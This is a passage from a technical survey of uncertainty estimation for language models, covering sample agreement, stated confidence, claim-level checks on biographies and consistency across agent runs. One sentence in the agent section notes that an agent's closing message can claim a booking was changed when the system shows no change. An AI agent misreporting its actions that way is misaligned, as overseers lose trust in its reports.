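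| Version | Claim | 7 right, 3 different wrong answers | 3 right, 7 identical wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sim-Correct | A right answer is more like the other right answers than a wrong answer is | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Sim-Separate | Right answers are more like one another than wrong answers are | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Sim-Any | A right answer is more like the other samples in general than a wrong answer is | 0.67 and 0 | 0.22 and 0.67 |

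Sim-Correct holds even in the last column, where the model gives the same wrong answer seven times out of ten. It will almost always hold when right answers look alike, so it is little help in deciding whether to trust the most common answer. A user without labels depends on Sim-Any, which fails badly in that column.

Xiao and colleagues collected 30 answers per question, five at each of six temperatures from 0.25 to 1.5. They measured the similarity of two answers by the share of words they had in common. They used eight datasets: three for answering questions, two for summarising news articles, and three for turning requests into database queries. The models dated from 2023 and 2024 and included IBM's Granite 13B and Meta's Code Llama 34B.

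For each version of the hypothesis, they used a one-sided t-test to check whether average similarity was higher for right answers. All three versions held on each of the eight datasets as a whole, and again with a second set of models. The difference was largest for Sim-Correct. On real Google searches, the difference for Sim-Any was 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

A difference over thousands of questions may not show up in a few, so Xiao and colleagues also split each dataset randomly into groups and counted how many passed the test at the 5% level. Sim-Any passed in 60% of groups of about five Google searches, and in 80% of groups of about four questions from Spider, a set of database requests. The evidence was weaker for summaries, which can be right in many different ways. A single question often has too few answers for a significant result, so these tests can't establish how often the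 assumption holds for individual questions.

Xiao and colleagues used an answer's average similarity to the other samples as a confidence score. Its AUROC was 0.82 on questions about a given text and 0.80 on trivia, both with Granite, and 0.74 on Spider with Code Llama. The model's average token probability had AUROCs of 0.75, 0.74 and 0.62 on the same tasks. The similarity results are close to those for semantic entropy, even though Xiao and colleagues matched answers only by shared words.

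On two of the three database datasets, the hypotheses held less strongly for a model fine-tuned on such requests than for one that had only seen examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that wrong answers may vary less after fine-tuning. Lyu and colleagues found a similar effect in Mistral 7B, a 2023 model. The Brier score for agreement (lower is better) was 0.183 for the base model and 0.216 for the instruction-tuned version. Most people use models that have been heavily fine-tuned.

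### An audit of GPT-4.1

The largest test of agreement on hard questions is Ding's *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), which analyses work by 53 people on a graduate computer science course. Each person compared two set-ups on the same questions: GPT-4.1 nano against GPT-4.1 mini, mini with and without chain-of-thought prompting, or mini against the full GPT-4.1. They drew 50 samples per question from each set-up at a temperature of 1, totalling 265,000 samples on 394 questions.

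The questions came from two tests. GPQA Diamond has graduate-level science questions with four options each. AIME is an American mathematics competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. Ding calculated the Spearman correlation between agreement and whether the majority answer was right. Here are the results without chain-of-thought, with those for mini taken from the comparison with the full model:

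| Model | Test | Average agreement | Majority right | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | GPQA | 0.76 | 40% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | GPQA | 0.82 | 52% | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | GPQA | 0.89 | 48% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | AIME | 0.39 | 23% | 0.47 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | AIME | 0.46 | 24% | 0.52 |
| GPT-4.1 | AIME | 0.46 | 17% | 0.31 |

Across the twelve combinations of set-up and test, the correlation ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. Ding calls this positive but weak, though part of the weakness comes from the measure. Because an answer is either right or wrong, the correlation can't exceed about 0.87 even if agreement ranks the answers perfectly. Ignoring ties, the 0.20 for GPT-4.1 on GPQA corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.62, and the 0.59 for mini on AIME corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87. Agreement was therefore nearly useless for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, but for mini on AIME it did better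 than semantic entropy's average on short factual answers.

GPT-4.1 had at least 80% agreement on 77% of the GPQA entries, where an entry is one runner's result on one question. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of these high-agreement entries and 52% of all entries, so accepting only high-agreement answers would have cut the error rate by just four percentage points. The same rule would have cut mini's error rate from 48% to 36%.

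Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before it answers, raised the share of mini's samples that were correct by about 7 percentage points on both tests. On GPQA, the error rate among its high-agreement answers fell from 39% to 28%. The correlation between agreement and correctness rose from 0.26 to 0.38 on GPQA, but the confidence interval for the change included zero. On AIME, the correlation barely changed, from 0.55 to 0.58. Ding concludes that chain-of-thought reliably improves accuracy but makes agreement at most slightly more informative.

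Lyu and colleagues had found a clearer benefit in older models, where asking for an explanation before the answer improved the Brier score for every model tested except the smallest LLaMA. This is consistent with Ding's result, because better calibration improves the Brier score even if agreement ranks the answers no better.

Some of the agreement on multiple-choice questions depends on where the options appear. Ding put the options of 48 GPQA questions into two new random orders and drew 50 samples for each order. The content of the majority answer stayed the same across the orders on only 35% of questions for mini and 56% for GPT-4.1. Mini's accuracy fell from 50% to 29% and GPT-4.1's from 46% to 39%, although with so few questions the confidence intervals overlap. Both models also chose option D only about 15% of the time. A user could guard against these position effects by shuffling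 the options between samples, which requires no extra samples.

The audit has several weaknesses. The runners wrote their own prompts, may have shared code, and did not record the exact model versions they used. Some GPQA questions also appear to be ambiguous or have incorrect reference answers, which would inflate the number of confident errors.

Ding checked the main finding in May 2026 by rerunning 48 GPQA questions with a fixed prompt, recorded model versions and 20 samples each. GPT-4.1 again had higher agreement than mini (0.89 against 0.82), and each got 48% of the questions right. That supports the finding that GPT-4.1 is overconfident. The correlations between agreement and correctness, 0.35 for GPT-4.1 and 0.41 for mini, were too close to show that agreement is less informative for the larger model, so that claim depends on the original data.

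A further check took ten samples per question from each of three newer Claude models on 48 GPQA questions. Claude Opus 4.7 had at least 80% agreement on 88% of the questions, and 36% of those high-agreement answers were wrong. For the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6, only 20% of high-agreement answers were wrong. Agreement also correlated more strongly with correctness for Sonnet (0.74) than for Opus (0.44). Ding interprets this as the same pattern as in GPT-4.1, but Sonnet's lead in overall accuracy, 63% to 58%, is a difference of about two questions.

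### Why the results differ

Multiple-choice tests limit what any uncertainty score can achieve, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, works out the limit for a model that either knows the answer or guesses at random. Let a be its accuracy, c the chance that a guess is right, and K the share of questions to which it knows the answer. Then:

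a = K + (1 − K)c, so K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

A perfect score would rank every known answer above every wrong one. But it could not tell lucky guesses from unlucky ones, so it would rank those correctly only half the time. The highest possible AUROC is therefore:

K/a + ½ × (1 − K)c/a

Google's Gemma 3 12B, a 2025 model, answered 38.6% of GPQA questions correctly, compared with 25% for random guessing. The formula implies that it could answer 18% of the questions without guessing, that more than half of its correct answers were lucky guesses, and that no score could have an AUROC above 0.735. Agreement over eight samples had an AUROC of 0.605. Althoubi tested eight models on two multiple-choice tests, and agreement was at least 0.094 below the limit in every case, so guessing explains only part of the gap between agreement and a perfect AUROC of 1.

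In open-ended mathematics, lucky guesses are rare and wrong answers can vary more. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, Alibaba's 2025 model, with its reasoning mode on and off. Agreement predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.96 on a standard set of competition math problems, compared with 0.74 to 0.77 on GPQA.

The mix of easy and hard questions can matter just as much. Suppose half the questions in a test are easy, each with 95% agreement, and the model gets 95% of them right. The other half are hard, each with 40% agreement, and it gets 30% right. The AUROC is 0.85, although agreement only separates the easy questions from the hard ones. On the hard half alone, the AUROC would be 0.5. A broad trivia set is more like the mixed test, while GPQA, which contains only difficult questions, is more like the hard half.

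*Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) points out that an AUROC pooled over many problems combines two abilities: telling problems a model tends to get right from those it tends to get wrong, and telling right samples from wrong ones on the same problem. The first is enough for an editor choosing which answers to check, but improving a vote by weighting samples requires the second. Althoubi tried seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five datasets, and none of the 280 combinations was significantly better than a plain majority vote.

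Agreement also can't rank answers that all have the maximum agreement. Suppose all the samples match on 80 questions out of 100, and half of those 80 answers are wrong. Even in the best case, where every answer with lower agreement is also wrong, the AUROC is only 0.67. GPT-4.1's results on GPQA were close to this, with an average agreement of 0.89.

The choice of label also affects the results. Besides the majority answer, Ding looked at the share of the 50 samples that were right, which is the chance that a randomly chosen sample is right. This share equals the agreement when the majority answer is right, but it is at most one minus the agreement when the majority answer is wrong, so in that case it tends to fall as agreement rises. A model will therefore look worse on this label if its majority answers are mostly wrong and better if they are mostly right.

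Ding's figures fit this. On GPQA, nano's majority answer was right only 40% of the time, and agreement correlated at 0.12 with the share of right samples and at 0.21 with whether the majority answer was right. For mini with chain-of-thought, whose majority answer was right 58% of the time, the correlations were 0.54 and 0.38 respectively. Farquhar and colleagues measured the correctness of a separate answer sampled at low temperature, so their figures are not directly comparable with either set of Ding's.

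### Stated confidence and newer reasoning models

For older models, agreement usually predicted correctness better than stated confidence did. Lyu and colleagues found this for two 2023 models, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the Brier score was 0.221 for agreement and about 0.27 for stated confidence. Ding compared the methods on 50 GPQA questions with GPT-4.1 mini, but the results were inconclusive because the confidence intervals were wide. Agreement had the highest correlation with correctness, at 0.31, followed by stated confidence at 0.21 and P(True) at 0.19. Ding could not extract a stated confidence from the replies to 11 of the questions.

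Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer, have changed the comparison. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open ones from 2025 on 17 tasks: OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. With several samples, they averaged the stated confidence of those that gave the majority answer. Their combined score is the mean of this figure and the agreement. The table shows the average AUROC:

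| Score | Mathematics | Science and related subjects | Humanities and other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, 1 sample | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Agreement, 2 samples | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement, 8 samples | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Stated confidence, 8 samples | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Combined score, 2 samples | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |

With eight samples, agreement predicted correctness less well than stated confidence on 13 of the 17 tasks. The clearest exceptions were law and AIME. On AIME, agreement scored 0.900 and stated confidence 0.817, but there were only 60 problems, and for gpt-oss-20b the standard error on the agreement figure was about 14 percentage points.

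Del and colleagues found that combining agreement with the model's stated confidence helped more than drawing extra samples. With two samples, agreement can only be 0.5 or 1, so most questions tie, and adding stated confidence breaks the ties. The weighting of the two scores hardly mattered. Combining them helped most when there were few samples, which is also when the two scores ranked questions least alike.

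Agreement might work less well for reasoning models because a single chain of thought may already consider and discard several possible answers. Del and colleagues point out that one sample could capture some of the uncertainty that an older model would show only across many samples. Consistent with this, for the same number of tokens, agreement was a much weaker signal for gpt-oss-20b at its high reasoning setting than at its low one.

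In Althoubi's Qwen3 experiments, which switched reasoning on and off without changing the model's weights, agreement also predicted correctness less well with reasoning on. Across four maths and multiple-choice tests other than the standard competition set, turning reasoning on lowered agreement's AUROC from 0.869 to 0.805 for the smaller model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one. Wrong answers to the same problem coincided more often with reasoning on. The drop in AUROC was modest and did not appear on every dataset, and reasoning made both models considerably more accurate.

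The most recent models in these comparisons come from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Comes from Experience*. Each cell shows the AUROC of agreement over ten samples, then that of the confidence stated with a single answer:

| Test | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Qwen3.5-397B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (multiple choice, many subjects) | 0.734, 0.809 | 0.786, 0.814 | 0.749, 0.851 |
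| SuperGPQA (graduate-level multiple choice) | 0.663, 0.659 | 0.700, 0.666 | 0.687, 0.696 |
| BBEH (hard reasoning puzzles) | 0.727, 0.748 | 0.771, 0.712 | 0.598, 0.670 |
| OlympiadBench (competition problems) | 0.909, 0.882 | 0.919, 0.827 | 0.865, 0.895 |

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, stated confidence did better than agreement on all four tests, at about a tenth of the cost. It was also better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.059 on SuperGPQA, compared with 0.241 for agreement. For Qwen3.5, agreement ranked answers better on three of the four tests, and for Gemini the results were mixed. Zhang and colleagues add that agreement still predicts correctness better on short factual questions that need little reasoning, which are closest to the ones that made semantic entropy well known.

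Part of the change may be that newer models state their confidence more accurately. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports that the Brier score fell from 0.213 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.103 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and from 0.251 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.145 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, also a recent model, scored 0.367, which is worse than giving every answer a confidence of 50%.

None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026. Testing agreement on those models will require harder questions, because we can't measure how well a score detects mistakes if the model makes too few. Sethi (2026), in *Consistency Is Not Correction*, had this problem when testing whether a system could use agreement to decide which answers to replace. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash made so few errors on 60 grade-school maths problems that even a perfect method could have corrected only four answers,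 and a statistically significant result required six.

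## Do the estimates work on long answers and multi-step tasks?

Agreement can help find errors in long answers, but this usually requires splitting the text into separate claims and scoring each one. In recent tests on biographies, the best claim-level scores had AUROCs of about 0.73 to 0.80. For agents (models that carry out tasks over many steps), results range from worse than guessing to above 0.9, depending largely on the task and on which parts of the runs researchers compare.

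### Splitting a text into claims

Suppose a model writes ten accurate biographies of Marie Curie. They will differ in wording, in order and in which facts they include. Few, if any, would imply one another, so each would probably form its own group and semantic entropy would reach its maximum. One biography can also mix true and false claims, and a single score for the whole text can't show which claims to check.

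Regenerating one sentence at a time doesn't solve the problem. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the new sentence may be about the person's family one time and their profession the next. The model is then uncertain about the order of the facts, not the facts themselves.

The usual remedy is to score claims:

1. A language model splits the answer into claims that each state one fact.
2. The original model answers the same prompt again, say ten times.
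3. An entailment model checks whether each new answer supports each claim.
4. The share of new answers that support a claim is the claim's score.

Here is an invented example with five claims from a biography of Curie and ten new samples:

| Claim | True? | Samples that support it | Samples that contradict it | Samples that don't mention it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was born in Warsaw | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
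| She shared the 1903 Nobel Prize in Physics | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| She discovered polonium with her husband | Yes | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| She taught at a women's college in Sèvres | Yes | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| She studied in Vienna before moving to Paris | No | 1 | 3 | 6 |

The average support is 0.70, which doesn't show that one claim is almost certainly worth checking. A biography in which every claim had a support of 0.70 would have the same average. An error is even harder to detect from the average of a longer text. If 24 claims have a support of 0.9 and a false one has 0.1, the average is 0.87, compared with 0.90 without the false claim.

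Low support can also mean that a fact is minor. The claim about Sèvres is true, but six samples leave it out. Counting only contradictions would give that claim a perfect score and still flag the one about Vienna. However, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues found in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) that support predicted errors better than the absence of contradiction for all five models they tested. This is probably because other samples often don't mention an invented detail, so nothing contradicts it.

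### Early experiments on biographies

SelfCheckGPT (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares an answer with other samples from the same model and needs no outside facts or access to the model's internals. Its test set, described in *SelfCheck-Eval* (Muhammed, Tuccari and colleagues, 2026), contains 238 passages that GPT-3.5 wrote in the style of Wikipedia biographies. Annotators graded all 1,908 sentences and found major errors in 39.9%, minor errors in 33.1% and none in 27.0%. Flagging every sentence would have been right 73% of the time, so a high share of correct flags on this test is less impressive than it sounds.

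Muhammed and colleagues tested three checks of this kind on the same biographies and on solutions by GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to 998 AIME mathematics problems. The checks worked well on the biographies. On the AIME problems they caught wrong solutions but often failed to identify correct ones. Similarity between the texts of two solutions is a poor guide to whether their answers agree, because solutions can share nearly every step and end with different answers, or take different routes to the same answer.

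In a 2024 study, Farquhar and colleagues tested claims by asking questions about them instead of comparing them with whole samples. GPT-4 wrote short biographies, averaging 442 characters, of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The researchers extracted 150 claims automatically and labelled each one true or false by hand. For each claim, a language model wrote questions that the claim might answer. GPT-4 answered each question three more times. The researchers calculated semantic entropy over those answers and the original claim, then averaged it over all the questions for that claim.

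The entropy of four answers can take only a few values, such as 0 if all four match, 0.56 nats if one differs, and 1.39 nats if all four differ. Averaging over several questions gives a finer scale. The method had a higher AUROC than asking GPT-4 whether the claim was likely to be true, and also beat a version of P(True) adapted to paragraphs. The test used 150 claims from one model, so it showed that the method could work but not how well it would work elsewhere.

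### Comparing claim-level methods

A more elaborate method, which Mingjian Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2024, also uses the claims in the new samples. It merges the claims from all the answers into one list and draws a network with a link between each claim and every answer that supports it. A claim's score is its centrality, a measure of how well connected it is. Bouchard and colleagues give the formula for one version, closeness centrality. With m answers and n claims, it is

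(m + 2(n − 1)) / sum of the claim's distances to everything else in the network

A claim is one link away from an answer that supports it and usually three from any other answer. Two claims are two links apart if they occur in the same answer. For the Curie example, with just the five claims and ten samples, the top of the fraction is 10 + 8 = 18. The Warsaw claim's total distance is also 18, so it scores 1. If the sample that mentions Vienna doesn't mention Sèvres, the Sèvres claim scores 18/32 = 0.56 and the Vienna claim 18/38 = 0.47. These scores rank the claims in the same order as the share of samples that support each one.

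The two methods also performed about equally well in practice. Bouchard and colleagues tested them on 500 biographies and 400 questions about science and geography. The models were Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Llama 4 Maverick, all from 2024 or 2025. Each wrote one answer and ten samples per question, and a language model labelled the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia. The table gives the range of AUROCs across the five models, using the best version of each method:

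| Method | Biographies | Science and geography |
|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that support the claim | 0.72–0.79 | 0.67–0.72 |
| Claim's centrality in the network | 0.73–0.80 | 0.66–0.72 |
| Agreement among answers to a question about the claim | 0.62–0.65 | 0.56–0.59 |
| Best method for scoring whole sentences | 0.65–0.72 | 0.57–0.67 |

The question method did worst because many small claims don't make good questions. One of the biographies claimed that Katherine Ryan was an actor. Ryan is also a comedian and a writer, so answers to "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?" can differ without any being wrong. "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. Farquhar and colleagues had used claims that combined several facts, which may explain their better results.

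The simple share also takes less computation. An answer had about 25 claims, so checking them against ten samples takes about 250 comparisons. The network method takes about 750 because the merged list is about three times as long. It also needs a language model to extract the claims from every sample. Bouchard and colleagues found almost no benefit from using more than five samples.

Whole-text comparison was still somewhat useful for ranking biographies. The average support for a biography's claims correlated at 0.56 to 0.73 with the share of its claims that were true. BERTScore, which uses a language model to compare two texts word by word, reached 0.54 to 0.67 without splitting the text. Semantic entropy over whole biographies reached only 0.31 to 0.47. Neither whole-text score shows where the errors are.

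A system can use these scores to remove claims with little support. When Bouchard and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the share of true claims rose from 72% to about 90%. For every 100 claims, that removes about 23 of the 28 false ones, but also about 27 of the 72 true ones. A user who wants a complete biography may prefer to see doubtful claims marked rather than removed.

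All these methods score each claim separately, but one mistake can lead to others. If a biography gives the wrong university, later sentences about the person's teachers may be wrong too. *IUQ* (2026) therefore raises the uncertainty of claims that come after an inconsistent one. This worked best when the effect faded exponentially with distance.

### Summaries, database queries and programs

The right test for agreement depends on what the output is for. In *SIMBA UQ*, Bhattacharjya, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) used one test for both summaries and text-to-SQL, in which a model turns a request into a database query. Like Xiao and colleagues, they drew 30 samples per input and scored each one by its average word overlap with the others. The table gives AUROCs for this score, the answer's average token probability, and a classifier they trained on correctness labels for half of the data.

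| Task and model | Word overlap | Token probability | Trained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of dialogues, Llama 3.3 70B | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Summaries of dialogues, Granite 3.1 8B | 0.72 | 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Database queries, Code Llama 34B | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Database queries, Granite 34B Code | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

The summary results need caution because Bhattacharjya and colleagues also used word overlap, this time with a reference summary, to decide which summaries were correct. A summary with typical wording could therefore score well on both measures and still contain a false statement. Checking the facts would require splitting each summary into claims, as with biographies.

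The correctness labels are more reliable for database queries, because a query counted as correct if it returned the same result as the reference query. But the agreement score still compared words, which can be misleading. For example, in the query "SELECT name FROM singer WHERE age > 30", changing the condition to "30 < age" doesn't affect the result, while changing it to "age > 50" selects different people. Both versions have the same overlap with the original, 0.78, because each shares seven of the nine distinct symbols found across the two queries being compared.

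Running the queries would separate the two cases, although different queries can return the same result on one database and different results on another. Word overlap still seems to work reasonably well. Bhattacharjya and colleagues compared it with measures designed for SQL on a harder set of requests and found it suitable there too.

Programs can also look completely different and do the same thing, so we can test whether they agree by running them on the same inputs and comparing the outputs. The inputs have to be varied, because two sorting programs may agree on ordinary lists and differ on an empty one. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that tests can check part of a program's correctness directly, which is an advantage over biographies. They found little research on uncertainty for coding agents, given how widely people use these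 agents.

### Comparing an agent's runs

An agent might search the web, edit files or change a customer's booking, and each action affects what it sees next. Lin, Lan and colleagues reviewed 120 papers to build a taxonomy of uncertainty in agents. They add three sources to epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty: unreliable tools and surroundings, uncertainty carried over from earlier steps, and messages from other agents. Repeating an agent's task mixes these sources, because a tool or a simulated customer may respond differently each time.

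The simplest approach is to run the whole task several times and count the different sequences of actions. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required several searches. Accuracy was 82–87% on questions where a model used at most two different sequences and 41–65% where it used four or more. Measures of consistency predicted failure with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.78. Answering only when three runs agreed gave 87–88% accuracy on the 54–62% of questions answered.

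Counting sequences breaks down on longer tasks, where one harmless extra action makes two runs count as different. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GraphACM*, instead compare the actions that runs take in the same situation, even if they reach it at different times. In one simulated household task, an agent had to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. Five of ten runs began by looking around, and five went straight to a countertop. Of the 45 possible pairs of runs, 20 chose the same first action, so consistency at that point was 0.44. All the runs later reached the same countertop and acted identically from there, for a consistency of 1. The score for the whole task is:

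sum over situations of (number of runs that reached it × consistency there) / total number of actions in all runs

A situation that only one run reaches counts as zero, so the score falls when runs wander apart.

Ma and colleagues tested three 2026 models, GPT-5.4 mini, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma 4 31B, with ten runs per task. They counted a task as a success if at least half the runs succeeded. The table gives the range of AUROCs for predicting success:

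| Test | Actions in the same situation | Number of different sequences | Agent's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.91–0.96 | 0.66–0.87 | 0.83–0.89 |
| AppWorld (tasks using apps) | 0.75–0.88 | 0.48–0.53 | 0.73–0.87 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.64–0.72 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.63–0.67 |

Some of the estimate's success on ALFWorld may come from the length of the runs. Failed tasks took 46–48 steps on average, and successful ones took 15–23. Returning to an earlier situation increases the total number of actions but not the sum above, so runs that are long and repetitive automatically get low scores. Lin, Lan and colleagues recommend comparing any such estimate with a prediction based only on the number of steps, but Ma and colleagues did not make this comparison.

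On WebShop, nearly every run follows the same pattern of searching, opening a product, choosing options and buying it. An agent can therefore buy the wrong product in much the same way each time. Some tasks had high consistency even though every run failed.

### What to compare, and what it costs

Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, compared several approaches on customer-service tasks and other tasks that involve using tools. They tested five models, including GPT-4o mini, gpt-oss-20b and the newer Qwen3.5-9B and MiniMax-M3. For each task they recorded one main run and three more samples, then tried to predict whether the main run had succeeded. The average below uses the best score of each type for each model and set of tasks:

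| What the score uses | Extra computation | Average AUROC | Highest AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities of the actions | None | 0.628 | 0.725 |
| The model's assessment of its own run | One call | 0.691 | 0.885 |
| Agreement between closing messages | Three runs and an entailment model | 0.603 | 0.832 |
| Agreement between types of action | Three runs | 0.705 | 0.849 |
| Agreement on the outcome, as judged by another model | Three runs and three short calls | 0.686 | 0.868 |

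The differences between the leading approaches are too small to show which is best. Picking the best score also favors agreement between actions, which had four versions, over agreement on outcomes, which had one. The closing message does poorly because it may only give the agent's account of what it did. For example, it can state that a booking was changed when the booking system shows no change.

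Comparing outcomes did worse than chance for GPT-4o mini on telecom support, with an AUROC of 0.342. The model succeeded on only 11% of those tasks, so most comparisons were between two failures, which can easily have the same outcome. Resampling only the next action, with the earlier steps fixed, took less compute but was also weak, with an AUROC of at most 0.588 for the same model on airline tasks. This method doesn't run the task past that action, so it may miss small differences that matter only because of what happens later.

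### Combining the scores of single steps

A score for each step could warn a user before the task is finished, but an estimate for the whole task has to combine the scores. The obvious way is to multiply them, which assumes that any wrong step ruins the task and that mistakes are independent. Under those assumptions, an agent with a 95% chance of getting each of 20 steps right has a 36% chance of success. Lin, Lan and colleagues show how the independence assumption can fail. Suppose each of two steps succeeds half the time. The product is 25%, but the chance that both succeed is 50% if they always succeed together and zero if each succeeds only when the other fails.

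In one experiment with Qwen3.5-9B on ALFWorld, a step counted as wrong if it took the agent further from its goal. Multiplying the true success rates of the first 20 steps would put the share of runs with no wrong step at 49%, but the actual share was 62%. Over 50 steps, the product was 14% and the actual share was 27%. The products were too low because mistakes were concentrated in certain runs. Overconfidence makes the product too high. On chains of four unrelated questions, a model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.16–0.20 for single answers, and multiplying the confidences raised the error to 0.36–0.53 for the whole chain.

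Other ways of combining step scores also need testing before use. Bouchard and Chauhan calculated Qwen3.5-9B's token probabilities on telecom tasks. Averaging over all steps gave an AUROC of 0.725, but using the first step alone gave 0.228. They also adapted SAUP, a 2025 method that gives more weight to steps that matter more in context. On customer service tasks, the best adaptation averaged 0.434, which is worse than guessing (0.5).

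Agents are also poor at forecasting success while they are working. Lin, Lan and colleagues asked agents to forecast success at every step of ALFWorld tasks. Forecasts from both Qwen3.5-9B and the older Llama 3.1 8B were less accurate than predictions from the step number alone, and Llama's had an AUROC of 0.293. Ma and colleagues got much better results from stated confidence on the same benchmark, but they used other models and asked about completed runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger 2026 model, was also overconfident when it forecast success on questions that required searches.

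The most successful agreement scores for agents therefore require complete runs, and often several. Ma and colleagues spent about $245 on GPT-5.4 mini for ten runs of 502 tasks, or roughly 50 cents per task for all ten runs. The larger obstacle may be that actions in the real world usually can't be reset after each run, as they can in a benchmark. A run that cancels a customer's flight affects a real booking, so the extra runs have to take place in a simulation or a copy of the system.

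## What does disagreement mean when several answers are right?

Most of the tests described so far used questions with one right answer, but many real questions have several. If a patient asks which medication to take for type 2 diabetes, metformin, sulfonylureas and DPP-4 inhibitors are all reasonable answers. On such questions, disagreement is a much poorer guide to a model's knowledge. In one direct test, estimates that had worked well on trivia did only slightly better than guessing.

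### Three cases where answers can vary

Some questions have several correct answers. For example, heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct when a model is asked to name one component of the fire triangle. If ten sampled answers split 4, 3 and 3 among them, agreement is only 0.4, even though every answer is right.

Other questions can be read in two ways. "When did *The Office* end?" could refer to the British series, which ended in 2003, or the American one, which ended in 2013. Each reading has one right answer, and only the asker knows which one they meant.

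An outcome can also be random, given the information available. Based on the memo about a healthcare company described earlier, the chance of default is 12.3%, and no model could do better than report that figure.

| Question | Ideal answer distribution | Entropy of samples that match it | If the model always gives one answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fire triangle | Any mix of the three components | 0 to 1.10 nats | Entropy 0, always right |
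| *The Office* | 2003 and 2013, as often as askers mean each series | 0.69 nats if half mean each | Entropy 0, wrong for half the askers |
| Company default | 12.3% yes, 87.7% no | 0.37 nats | Entropy 0, wrong 12.3% of the time if the answer is "no" |

If a company has a 12.3% chance of defaulting, a model that must answer yes or no to whether it will default is right most often if it always says no. Its samples then all agree, which hides the risk of default. If the model instead said yes in 12.3% of samples, it would be right only 78.4% of the time.

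A model that knows nothing about fire and guesses among three answers would also have an entropy near 1.10 nats.

### Why a single right answer matters

Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Certainty*, explain mathematically why the usual estimates work when there is one right answer and why they can fail when there are several. Let p* be the true distribution of answers and p the model's. They split the total uncertainty, measured by the cross-entropy of the two distributions, as follows:

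total uncertainty = entropy of p* + KL divergence of p from p*

The entropy of p* is the aleatoric part, and the KL divergence, the model's distance from the truth, is the epistemic part.

When a question has one right answer, the entropy of p* is zero and the epistemic part is −ln p(right answer). High entropy in the model's samples then guarantees high epistemic uncertainty. For example, if there are three possible answers and the entropy is at least 1 nat, no answer, including the right one, can have a probability above 55%. The epistemic uncertainty is therefore at least −ln 0.55, or 0.60 nats.

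Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee. If the entropy is below 0.2 nats, one answer has a probability of about 95% or more, but that answer may be wrong. If it is wrong, the epistemic uncertainty is at least −ln 0.05, or about 3 nats. Tomov and colleagues show that these confident errors must be rare if the model's average loss is small. Suppose the average loss is 0.3 nats and the model is this confident on 80% of questions. Then at most 0.3 / (3 × 0.8), or 12.5%, of its confident answers can be wrong. Calculating the average loss requires correctness labels, and the bound doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

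With several right answers, p* could be any distribution, and both guarantees disappear. Suppose a model gives heat, fuel and oxygen a third each. If all three are equally right, its epistemic uncertainty is zero, but if only one is right, that uncertainty is ln 3, or 1.10 nats. For any model distribution, p* might match it exactly or put all its probability on the model's least likely answer. No formula that uses only the model's distribution can distinguish these cases, so a better measure of spread would not solve the problem.

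Ensembles have a similar weakness. If three models each assign probability 1 to a different component, their mutual information is 1.10 nats, the highest possible value. But their averaged prediction assigns each component a probability of one third, which may be exactly right, just as the mean of the five widely spread reward heads was.

### Building a true answer distribution

To test this, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with a known p*. They started from *MAQA* (2024), whose questions have several right answers, and AmbigQA, whose questions are ambiguous. For each question, they counted how often each right answer appeared with the question's keywords in English Wikipedia, and used an entailment model to check that the passages stated the relevant fact. For the fire triangle, they found 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, which gives probabilities of about 35%,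 36% and 29%. They obtained distributions for 468 questions from MAQA and 2,553 from AmbigQA.

They tested models from 2024 and 2025 with 30 samples per question. The score is the chance that, of two questions, the one with the higher estimate also has the higher true epistemic uncertainty, so 0.5 is guessing. The models in this table had no instruction tuning:

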